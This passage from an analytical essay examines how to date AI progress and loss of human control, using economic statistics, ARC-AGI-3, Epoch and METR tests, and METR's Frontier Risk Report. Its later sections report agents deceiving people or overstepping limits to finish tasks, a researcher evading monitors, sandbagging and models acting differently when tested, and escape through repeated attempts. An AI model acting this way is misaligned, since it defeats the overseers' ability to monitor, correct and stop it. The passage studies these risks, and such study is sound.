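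The theorem also concerns behavior over an unlimited future. A checker can decide whether a program will do something forbidden within its next million steps, at least when it has all the program's inputs, by running a copy in isolation for that many steps. Nobody can supply all the inputs in advance for an AI system that responds to the whole internet. But control, as with the thermostat, depends more on correcting errors in time than on predicting them. Undecidability doesn't settle whether people can do that with a particular system, so finding out requires tests on that system.

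## Economic statistics

A capability score has no natural scale, so an analyst can trigger or prevent a growth alarm just by rescaling the score. Economic output has a more settled scale, because statisticians add up what people pay for goods and services and correct for inflation. Governments publish the total every quarter. If AI progress became explosive and spread through the economy, growth in that total should eventually rise far above its historical range. It is less clear how soon this would happen, or whether it would reveal anything about control.

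### Why cheap computing may not be enough

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) described a boundary after which growth rises sharply because improvements in computing and AI cascade through the economy. A revised version (Nordhaus 2017) puts the boundary at growth of 20 percent a year. The final paper came out in 2021.

Fast progress in computing does not by itself produce such growth. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, yet US productivity growth peaked in the 1950s. Nordhaus's explanation is that an economy also needs labour, energy and materials. Consumers also need goods, such as food, that digital output cannot replace.

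The outcome therefore depends on how easily firms can replace other inputs with computing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labour, firms use about σ percent more of it per hour of work. If the relative price halves and σ is 2, firms use four times as much computing per hour of work and spend twice as much on it. If σ is 0.5, they use 1.4 times as much and spend about 30 percent less. So when σ is below 1, computing takes a shrinking share of spending as it improves, and further improvements matter less and less.

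In Nordhaus's model,

growth of output = α × growth of effective capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour,

where α is capital's share of income and effective capital counts both the amount of capital and its quality. If effective capital grows by 15 percent a year and labour doesn't grow, output grows by 3 percent when α is 20 percent and by 12 percent when α is 80 percent. If σ is above 1, α rises towards 100 percent. Higher output also pays for more capital, so growth keeps accelerating. It passes every finite rate, but output itself is finite on every date, so this is not a finite-time singularity.

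The acceleration can take a long time to appear. Nordhaus ran a simulation in which σ was 1.25, labour was constant and the quality of capital improved by 10 percent a year. Growth rose beyond the range of his chart after about 70 years. With that σ, effective capital has to grow 32-fold to double the ratio of capital's income to labour's, and nearly 8,000-fold to raise capital's share of income from 40 to 80 percent. Growth in the simulation became conspicuous, at about 20 percent a year, only when capital's share reached 80 percent.

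### Nordhaus's six tests

The 2017 version tests the US economy for six signs that this process has begun. Nordhaus found that σ between capital and labour was too close to 1 to tell whether it was above or below, and the theory depends on which. Productivity growth was not accelerating, and capital was not growing faster than output. He also looked for gains that official figures had missed. If computers were improving much faster than those figures recorded, the industries that use them should have shown surprisingly rapid productivity growth, but they didn't.

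The other two results were weakly positive. Computing equipment, software and similar assets made up a growing share of all capital, though at the current rate they would take more than a century to dominate. Capital's share of income had also risen, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. Nordhaus estimated that if this trend continued, the share would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

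The estimate of 2100 is fragile because he dated the acceleration by extending a straight line. In his own model, capital's share rises faster as effective capital grows faster, so the estimate could be too late. Contributors to *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, also objected that it used a fairly short run of data and made strong assumptions about technology. One still counted the slow trends as evidence against an early singularity.

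### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates this work. It follows twelve US indicators of a transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests and dropped three.

| Nordhaus's test | His result in 2017 | The lab's decision | Grade in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
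| Capital substitutes easily for labour | Ambiguous | Dropped, because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain | None |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Kept, as two series | Neutral for both |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but about a century away | Kept | Strong |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped, because the ratio could move either way | None |
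| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Positive, but over a century away | Kept, as three series | One strong, two mild |
| Official figures miss productivity gains | Negative | Dropped until the lab has a regular measure | None |

Nordhaus counted the lack of a rise in the ratio of capital to output as evidence against a singularity. But the lab expects that the ratio might rise at first, while companies build machines that do not yet produce much, and fall later, when each machine produces more. If that is right, a flat ratio is weak evidence in either direction.

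The lab also added output growth, interest rates, two energy series and two measures of how much of a product's price ultimately goes to capital. For example, suppose a laptop sells for $1,000. The assembler pays $100 in wages, keeps $200 as a return on its capital and buys $700 of parts. If the parts makers pay $210 of that in wages, directly or through their own suppliers, workers receive $310 in all and capital receives 69 percent of the price. At 100 percent, machines would be making machines without paid labour anywhere in the supply chain. Of the economic measures, capital's share comes closest to Roden's test of independence from people, although a factory that spends almost nothing on wages may still stop without its one technician. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly.

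On 1 July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab graded two indicators as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found no decisive evidence. The mild ones were interest rates, electricity generation and two of the information capital series. The lab's grades for May, given in its research note *AI Economic Indicators* (2026, last updated 10 August), were two strong, three mild and seven showing no evidence. Both sets came out before the official figures for the third quarter.

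### A strong grade for an old trend

To grade an indicator, the lab first fits a straight trend to its history, usually from 1997 to 2019, allowing for the tendency of high or low values to persist. It then simulates many alternative histories and uses them to generate values that might have followed 2019. Finally, it compares the latest one-year average with those simulated values. An average at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence, one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild, one between the 20th and the 80th as neutral, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory.

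The lab holds the simulated values around the level the old trend had reached in 2010 instead of extending the trend, so an indicator can get a strong grade just by continuing to rise as it did before.

Suppose capital's share was 40 percent in 2010 and has averaged 45 percent over the past year. The lab converts each share *s* to ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which gives −0.405 for 2010 and −0.201 for the past year. If the simulated averages form a bell curve centred on −0.405 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the current value is 2.6 standard deviations above the centre, beyond the 99th percentile, and the grade is strong. Suppose instead that the old trend rose by 0.0125 a year on this scale, or about 0.3 percentage points. It would have reached −0.205 by 2026. With the simulations centred there, 45 percent would fall at about the 52nd percentile, and the grade would be neutral.

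The lab chose the 2010 level because it treats a persistent trend as evidence in itself and doesn't want an indicator that had been falling to earn a high grade just for falling more slowly. This is reasonable for tracking a long process of automation, but it makes the strong grade for capital's share nearly useless for dating anything recent. The lab says the share is continuing its historical upward trend. Nordhaus had already scored the same test as positive using data up to 2015, and he warned that housing and measurement errors might explain much of the rise. If the share would have kept rising without modern AI, its rise isn't evidence of AI's effect. A break above the old trend would be more informative, though economists would still have to rule out other causes.

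The cut-offs give the tracker a stated rate of false alarms, which most proposed markers lack. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the twelve indicators were independent, the chance of two or more strong grades would be about 12 percent, and the chance of six or more mild or strong grades about 2 percent. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the indicators overlap. Three of them measure the share of software, research or computing equipment in the capital stock. Both figures also assume that trends from long before 2010 did not continue.

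### The third quarter of 2026

US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). That is fast for the United States, but the rate fell from 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.2 percent in the fourth, so one fast quarter is no sign of a lasting change. It is also less than one-fourth of Nordhaus's threshold.

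The first estimate of US third-quarter growth was 3.4 percent, later revised to 4.3 percent. According to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because statisticians had new data on its prices. If they lower their estimate of software prices, the same spending counts as more software, so measured output rises. A revision like this can look like faster growth even if people and businesses did nothing differently.

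Productivity has a similar problem. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' preliminary estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was that output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the year. Its *Productivity and Costs* (2026), dated 8 December, raised that to 2.4 percent. The annual rate for the quarter alone went from 3.6 to 4.9 percent, the highest since 2020. But the yearly increase is barely above the average of 2.2 percent since 1947, and manufacturing productivity fell slightly.

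Labour's share of output was 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) had reported 53.8 percent, then a record low, for the fourth quarter of 2025. If that figure was not later revised, the share fell by 1.1 percentage points in nine months, about three times the pace Nordhaus had measured. He counted everything that doesn't go to workers as capital's share. By that definition, capital's share would reach 80 percent around 2049 at the new pace and around 2096 at his. Nine months of data are too few for a reliable forecast, but the gap of almost half a century shows how little the data constrain the date.

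National averages can hide a large change that affects few people. Stanford's research note follows 25,000 US firms that use the payroll company ADP. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8 percent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2 percent a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations still grew by 1.1 percent a year. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4 percent of the sample's workers at the start, so even a steep decline among them barely affects the total. The cause is disputed, and one study cited in the note attributes a similar pattern to remote work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks but calls the evidence for the whole economy "early and mixed".

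### What the spending implies

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates future growth from companies' investment, which reflects what they expect. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 add up to about $755 billion. In the simplest version of the model, the capital a firm wants is proportional to its productivity, so firms that suddenly want much more capital must expect to become much more productive. To justify the investment projected through 2027, productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7.

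That boom alone would add about 5 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030. The model then gives another boom of the same size a 50 percent chance in each of two years. The resulting scenarios add between 5 and 58 points by 2030, and the introduction gives about 40 for the scenario the paper calls the singularity. Spread evenly over four years, the largest of these gains would add only about 12 percent a year, so an economy could go through what this paper calls the singularity without meeting Nordhaus's definition of one.

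The method is forward-looking, but it measures companies' beliefs, and many companies can make the same mistake. They might also invest because they fear being left behind, even if they doubt that the average project will be profitable. Investment also complicates the growth figures, because building a data centre adds to output before the centre is put to use. Wachter and Wachter report that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of US growth in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025.

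Their model also weakens one of Stanford's indicators, interest rates. Rates should rise if people expect to be much richer, because they have less reason to save. But in the model, expected long-term growth of about 7 percent a year raises the risk-free rate by only about half a percentage point, because the future is so uncertain that people still want safe savings. Low interest rates would therefore be poor evidence that investors had ruled out a boom.

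### From output to control

The growth rate alone would not show whether humans had lost control of AI, even in a clear economic singularity. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect that if machines could do all valuable work, output growth might approach the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. Such growth could occur with AI that serves people well or after a hostile AI takeover.

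Growiec and Prettner argue that competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI, and that keeping people, who are much slower, involved would severely limit growth. If they are right, years of 20 percent growth would be good evidence that people no longer made most decisions. But people can delegate decisions without losing control. For example, the owner of an automated factory may approve no decisions all year and still be able to shut it down.

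Humans could also lose control while economic growth looked normal. Kokotajlo argued against using GDP to forecast AI timelines because the point of no return could come before growth speeds up. The abilities that matter most for escape need not produce anything that people buy. The July breach at Hugging Face had no visible effect on national output. Businesses may also spend years reorganising around a new technology, and Growiec and Prettner note that productivity can stagnate or even fall during that time.

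Official statistics add further delay. Suppose growth jumps from 2 to 6 percent on 1 January and stays there. An observer will accept that growth has changed only when its average over the past year exceeds 4.5 percent. That average is 3 percent after one quarter, 4 after two and 5 after three. If the first estimate takes a month to publish, the observer detects the change at the end of October, ten months after it happened. In Li and colleagues' illustration of explosive progress, the whole process takes less than seventeen months.

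Defenders of these measures reply that large effects must eventually appear in them. The Stanford lab chose direct measures of economic impact over more speculative leading indicators because a transformation "should ultimately become visible" there. Nordhaus likewise expected the decline of human labour to "flash warning signals" in time for people to respond. This is a good answer to the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, since growth and productivity would look very different by now if it had. It is much weaker as reassurance about control, because it sets no limit on how long the effects could take to appear.

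Normal economic figures are stronger evidence that people are still in control if a loss of control would probably have disturbed those figures. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that people have already lost control, and is certain that growth would look normal if they had not. If a loss of control had a 90 percent chance of affecting the growth figures by now, seeing normal growth should lower that person's estimate from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If the chance was only 30 percent, the estimate should fall to about 7 percent.

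Labour's share is more relevant to gradual disempowerment than to a sudden escape. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose bargaining power as institutions stop needing their work, and a record low is what we would expect if they are right. But the share measures only income from work, and people can also have influence as owners and voters. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages rise extremely fast even as labour's share falls towards zero, and income from capital still reaches people as long as they own the companies. The series would be more informative alongside figures on who owns capital and whether they can still direct it.

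These statistics may be most useful for estimating what it would cost to regain control. In Wachter and Wachter's scenarios, AI makes up between 8 and 39 percent of the economy by 2030. Switching all of it off for a month would directly cost about 0.7 percent of a year's output at the low end and more than 3 percent at the high end, not counting losses at other businesses that could not work without it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control depends on whether recovery is extremely costly, so the same technical failure might count as a loss of control in 2030 but not in 2026.

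## Controlled tests of AI systems

Official statistics take months to reflect a change in AI, but researchers can test a model on the day they get access to it. They choose the task, set the conditions and compare the result with what people achieve. Most of these tests measure ability, so at best they can show when AI matched human performance. Researchers use a few others to study what a model could do against the people supervising it, and whether it would try.

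### The Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing described an "imitation game", now called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. Researchers have claimed for years that AI systems pass reliably. Seth told Live Science that the test measures human gullibility, and that what it takes to convince people keeps changing. A chatbot could fool 60 percent of judges one year and only 30 percent five years later, once people had learned its habits. It would go from passing to failing without any change to its code, so the test can't show when anything about the machine changed.

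### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is scored by counting moves instead of using a judge. It is a set of puzzles that resemble simple video games, built by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests for AI. Each puzzle, or environment, is a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player has a few keys, can sometimes click on a cell, and gets no instructions. She might press a key, see a block slide, notice that it stops at a wall, and gradually work out what counts as winning. The puzzles contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowing a lot about the world is little help.

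The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, explains how it set the human standard. It paid members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each environment, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them solved every level at first sight. For each level, the number of actions taken by a middle-ranking successful player became the baseline, *h*. An AI system that finishes the level in *a* actions scores

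(*h*/*a*)²,

with a cap on the credit for unusually fast solutions and nothing for an unfinished level. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25 percent. One that needs five times as many scores 4 percent, and at about that point the foundation ends the attempt.

When the test launched in March 2026, four leading models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 percent. A finished level earned at least about 4 percent of its possible score, so even the best model could have finished no more than about an eighth of the levels, weighted so that later levels count for more. The models therefore mostly failed to work out the games, rather than just playing them slowly. The foundation wrote in its paper that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation and paradigm-shifting innovation were "still well outside our reach".

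The scores then rose from 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July to 99.95 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 on 2 September, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. But the September figure depends on how the testers connected the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent on the standard set-up and 99.9 percent on an adapted one. The standard set-up gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one uses features that the model's developer built for long conversations, including one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves.

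In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100 percent, on the adapted set-up. It scored 70.3 percent on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard set-up. Its best listed score is 97.7 percent. The choice of set-up therefore changes which model is ahead and whether either has matched people.

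According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rules out software made for this particular test but accepts general settings available to every paying customer. ARC Prize had good reason to worry about special software. With a program that university researchers had built around it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one environment but stayed at 0 on another. By Chollet's rule, the adapted scores count and AI reached parity on this test in September. ARC Prize still believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system able to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, should be able to solve the games on the standard set-up. No model had done that by late November.

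"Humans can solve 100 percent" means that at least one person solved each environment. Anyone who gave up on a level would have scored nothing for it, so the average tester would have scored below 100 percent, and AI probably overtook that person somewhat before it reached the official mark. Including cost would make the date later. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000 for 55 environments, or about $340 each, while the human testers received about $13 per attempt and $5 more for each success.

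On the adapted set-up and at its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. It calls the result a major milestone but declines to call the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and the real world is much messier.

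### Work at Epoch AI

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and staff judged the results by the standard they expect of human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65 percent.

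*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models in November. None met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the perfect ARC-AGI-3 score, averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached contractor level on one task, analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

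That last weakness matters for self-improvement, because a system that proposes a hundred changes to its successor gains little if it can't tell which ones are improvements. People may therefore still be needed to judge the changes for some time after AI has taken over most of the work, although companies might not keep them in that role.

Differences between the tests may explain how one model can beat people at unfamiliar games and still fall short on every office task. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks often contain tasks that are easy to grade, that their designers often calibrate them against earlier AI instead of people, and that developers sometimes train models for the test. It is easy to check whether a player has won a game, but deciding whether a research article is finished takes an editor with good judgement. ARC Prize also compared models with members of the public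 recruited without regard to skill, while Epoch compared them with people it had hired to do the work being tested. Moreover, a model can average 82 percent and still fail every task, because work that is mostly right can be unusable, as a contract would be if 18 percent of its clauses were wrong.

Eleven tasks from one small employer are a limited sample, and the results may not last. Hong and colleagues write that Anson Ho, who works with them, had earlier tried to automate his own job. AI failed at all of his tasks, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

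### When did parity arrive?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage set a far higher standard. They drew up ten tasks that AI should do at least as well as the best human experts before anyone calls it AGI. According to Live Science, these include writing Oscar-worthy screenplays, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and making Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries. Marcus called the idea that AI had already gone beyond AGI "laughable".

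These tasks are broader than a grid game, but it would be hard to use them to date when an AI passed the test. A clerk can check a brief for invented cases in an afternoon, but Nobel committees often wait decades to see whether a discovery mattered, so a machine could pass that part of the test in 2027 and nobody would be sure until the 2040s. The list also requires more than any one person can do. A great screenwriter who knows no chemistry would fail, so it tests whether AI has matched the combined best of humanity.

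*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) uses a definition between these extremes: AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. Mollick judges that Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it, though it is still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Epoch AI also has models play a board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, with eight practice rounds before two that count. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass the median human player.

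| Test | Human standard | When AI met it |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Judges can't tell the machine from a person | Years ago, by some researchers' accounts |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up | Actions needed by a middle-ranking successful player | September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | The same | Not by late November 2026 |
| *Earthborne Rangers* | The median player's result | With GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 |
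| Epoch's own work | What Epoch expects of an employee | Not by November 2026 |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | The best human experts | Not yet, according to Marcus in 2026 |

The uneven results fit the objection that intelligence has no single scale. No test in the table is obviously the right one, so someone who wants an early or late date for parity can find a respectable test to support it. Anyone who names the test and set-up in advance can't adjust the date this way.

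### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task AI can handle rather than trying to identify a single moment when AI matches humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed this measure, called the 50 percent time horizon, which expresses a model's ability in units of human working time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR first pays skilled professionals, mostly in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, to complete each task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. In a simple form, the curve is

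*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the time a person needs and *k* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the values of *h* and *k* that best fit the results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is exactly one half, so *h* is the time horizon. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the agent should succeed at 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

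The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

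The human times also come from people new to the project. An experienced employee might need 20 minutes for a task that takes a newly hired contractor two hours, so a horizon based on contractors' times makes AI look more capable than one based on experienced employees' times.

### Beyond 16 hours

In May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To locate the 50 percent point, testers need plenty of tasks that the model usually fails, and METR was running out of them. The suite had grown to 228 tasks by January, but only 31 of those took eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR had timed people on just five of the 31 and had estimated the rest.

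The width of that interval makes it difficult to date when models crossed 16 hours. Going from 8.5 to 55 hours takes about 2.7 doublings, or almost eleven months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Based on this measurement alone, the crossing could have happened almost anywhere in that span.

METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is faster than one of METR's own staff expected. *I underestimated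 AI capabilities (again)* describes that staff member's earlier guess that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of passing 40. Within weeks of the guess, Claude Opus 4.6 was solving 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

The update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The horizon of a working week therefore applies to tasks that mostly have answers a computer can check, and the horizon for designing a good experiment may be much shorter.

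METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if the human times were consistently wrong by as much as one person normally differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 3.6 months per doubling, the date when AI reaches any given horizon would then move by more than four months either way.

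However, doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid doublings in this easier range could look like the start of an explosion even if the models were improving at their usual pace. The rolling test for faster-than-exponential growth has the same problem with scales.

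It isn't clear that 50 percent is the right success rate for judging control. A company that relies on an agent to run its payroll wants a rate closer to 99 percent. METR says it would need many more tasks to measure a rate that high. But a system trying to escape its supervisors might need to succeed only once. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance and nobody noticed the failures, 20 independent attempts would give it an 88 percent chance of escaping. If supervisors noticed the first failure and shut it down, its chance would stay close to 10 percent. The danger therefore depends on the supervisors as well as the model, and a test of the model's ability doesn't measure how well they would respond.

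### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, did include the supervisors. It examined whether AI agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to non-public information such as how staff used them. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over its conclusions, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

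The assessment covered February and March 2026 and looked for means, motive and opportunity. On means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR based these findings on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies.

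To assess motive, the researchers collected incidents from public reports, company disclosures and their own tests. They rated how far each agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had done to conceal this. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that cheats to finish a job is a different problem from one that wants lasting independence, though it could still start a rogue deployment if that helped with the job.

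The evidence on opportunity was mixed. The most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so reading that reasoning was likely to reveal bad intentions. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model got past the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thought that evading the monitors would be very hard for current models, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes.

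METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. The first limit concerns oversight and the second concerns control. Under the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition, a small rogue deployment that a company could find and end would not be a loss of control.

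This evidence is unusually useful for dating an escape because it supports an earliest possible date. If METR was right, agents inside these four companies had not escaped beyond recovery by March 2026. The finding does not cover other developers, systems already released to the public, or a gradual loss of human influence in which no AI system disobeys. It is also an expert judgement with no known error rate, and it goes out of date quickly. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of software tasks that models could complete would have grown more than fourfold between the end of March and the end of November.

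METR recommends repeating such assessments at intervals instead of assessing each model only at release. Like regular shutdown drills, repeated assessments would narrow down when a company could have lost the ability to stop its agents, provided each assessment was accurate.

### When a model recognises a test

That assumption is hardest to defend when the model can tell that someone is testing it. Drivers slow down when they see a police car, so an officer who records speeds from one learns little about how people drive when no police are in sight. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass many tests without being safe to deploy.

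A clean test record is weaker evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. For example, a model might break an important rule in one of every 20 real jobs. If it can't tell tests from real work, its chance of getting through 100 independent tests without a violation is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, so a clean record would be strong evidence that a model breaks the rule less often than that. If it recognises 90 of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other ten are informative, and the chance of a clean record rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. The testers see 100 passes in either case and may not know which ten were informative.

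Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. A learner in a driving simulator may run a red light because no one can get hurt, and a model that thinks it is in a simulation might likewise break a rule it would otherwise follow. This makes a failed test harder to interpret, but the failure is still worrying because the model could mistake a real situation for a simulation.

Tests of ability have the same weakness. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a case from an earlier test in the series. While solving a puzzle that used numbers for colours, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The ARC puzzles use this code, but nobody had given it to the model or mentioned the test's name. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the puzzles were well represented in the model's training. Such familiarity can raise a model's score above what it would achieve on something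 new. A model that knew it was being tested might also do worse on purpose, for example if it expected a high score to bring tighter restrictions. Testers would then think the ability had emerged later than it did.

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be holding back strategically, and it also exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. The GPT-5 check and much of the reassurance in the Frontier Risk Report depend on written reasoning that people can read and that reflects what the model is doing. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)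 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. A clean test result will therefore be weaker evidence for a later model than it was for GPT-5, unless testers find another way to confirm it.

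## Laboratory records of AI doing AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that testing what a model can do on a set task doesn't show whether AI is already helping to build the next model, or how much it helps. To learn that, outsiders depend on what AI companies record about their own work and choose to publish. Anthropic has published figures on four quantities that are easy to confuse.

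The share of code is the fraction of new code that AI writes. The share of research is the fraction of all research work that AI leads, including planning experiments and interpreting results. Speed-up is how much faster research goes with AI than without it. Growth in capability is how quickly the models improve, which also depends on the computing power used to train them. AI could write nearly all of a company's code without the company's models improving any faster than before.

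### Ninety percent of the code

Code is the easiest of these to count. The 80% figure in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* dates from around the middle of 2026. In August, Anthropic said Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Infobae reported that an October securities filing put the share at over 90 percent for September.

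The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much code is written in total. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day. If she now writes 10 and AI writes 90, the AI share is 90 percent and total output hasn't changed. If she still writes 100 and AI adds 900, the AI share is also 90 percent, but total output is ten times as high.

Even ten times as much code need not make research much faster. Suppose a project takes ten days, of which five go on coding and five on running experiments and deciding what they mean. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes five and a half days. If the coding took no time at all, the project would still take five. In general, when AI speeds up a fraction *f* of the work by a factor *s*,

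speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

With *f* at one half and *s* at 10, the speed-up is 1.8, and no value of *s* can raise it above 2. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web reports an example at Anthropic, where Claude produced code faster than people could review it, so review became the constraint.

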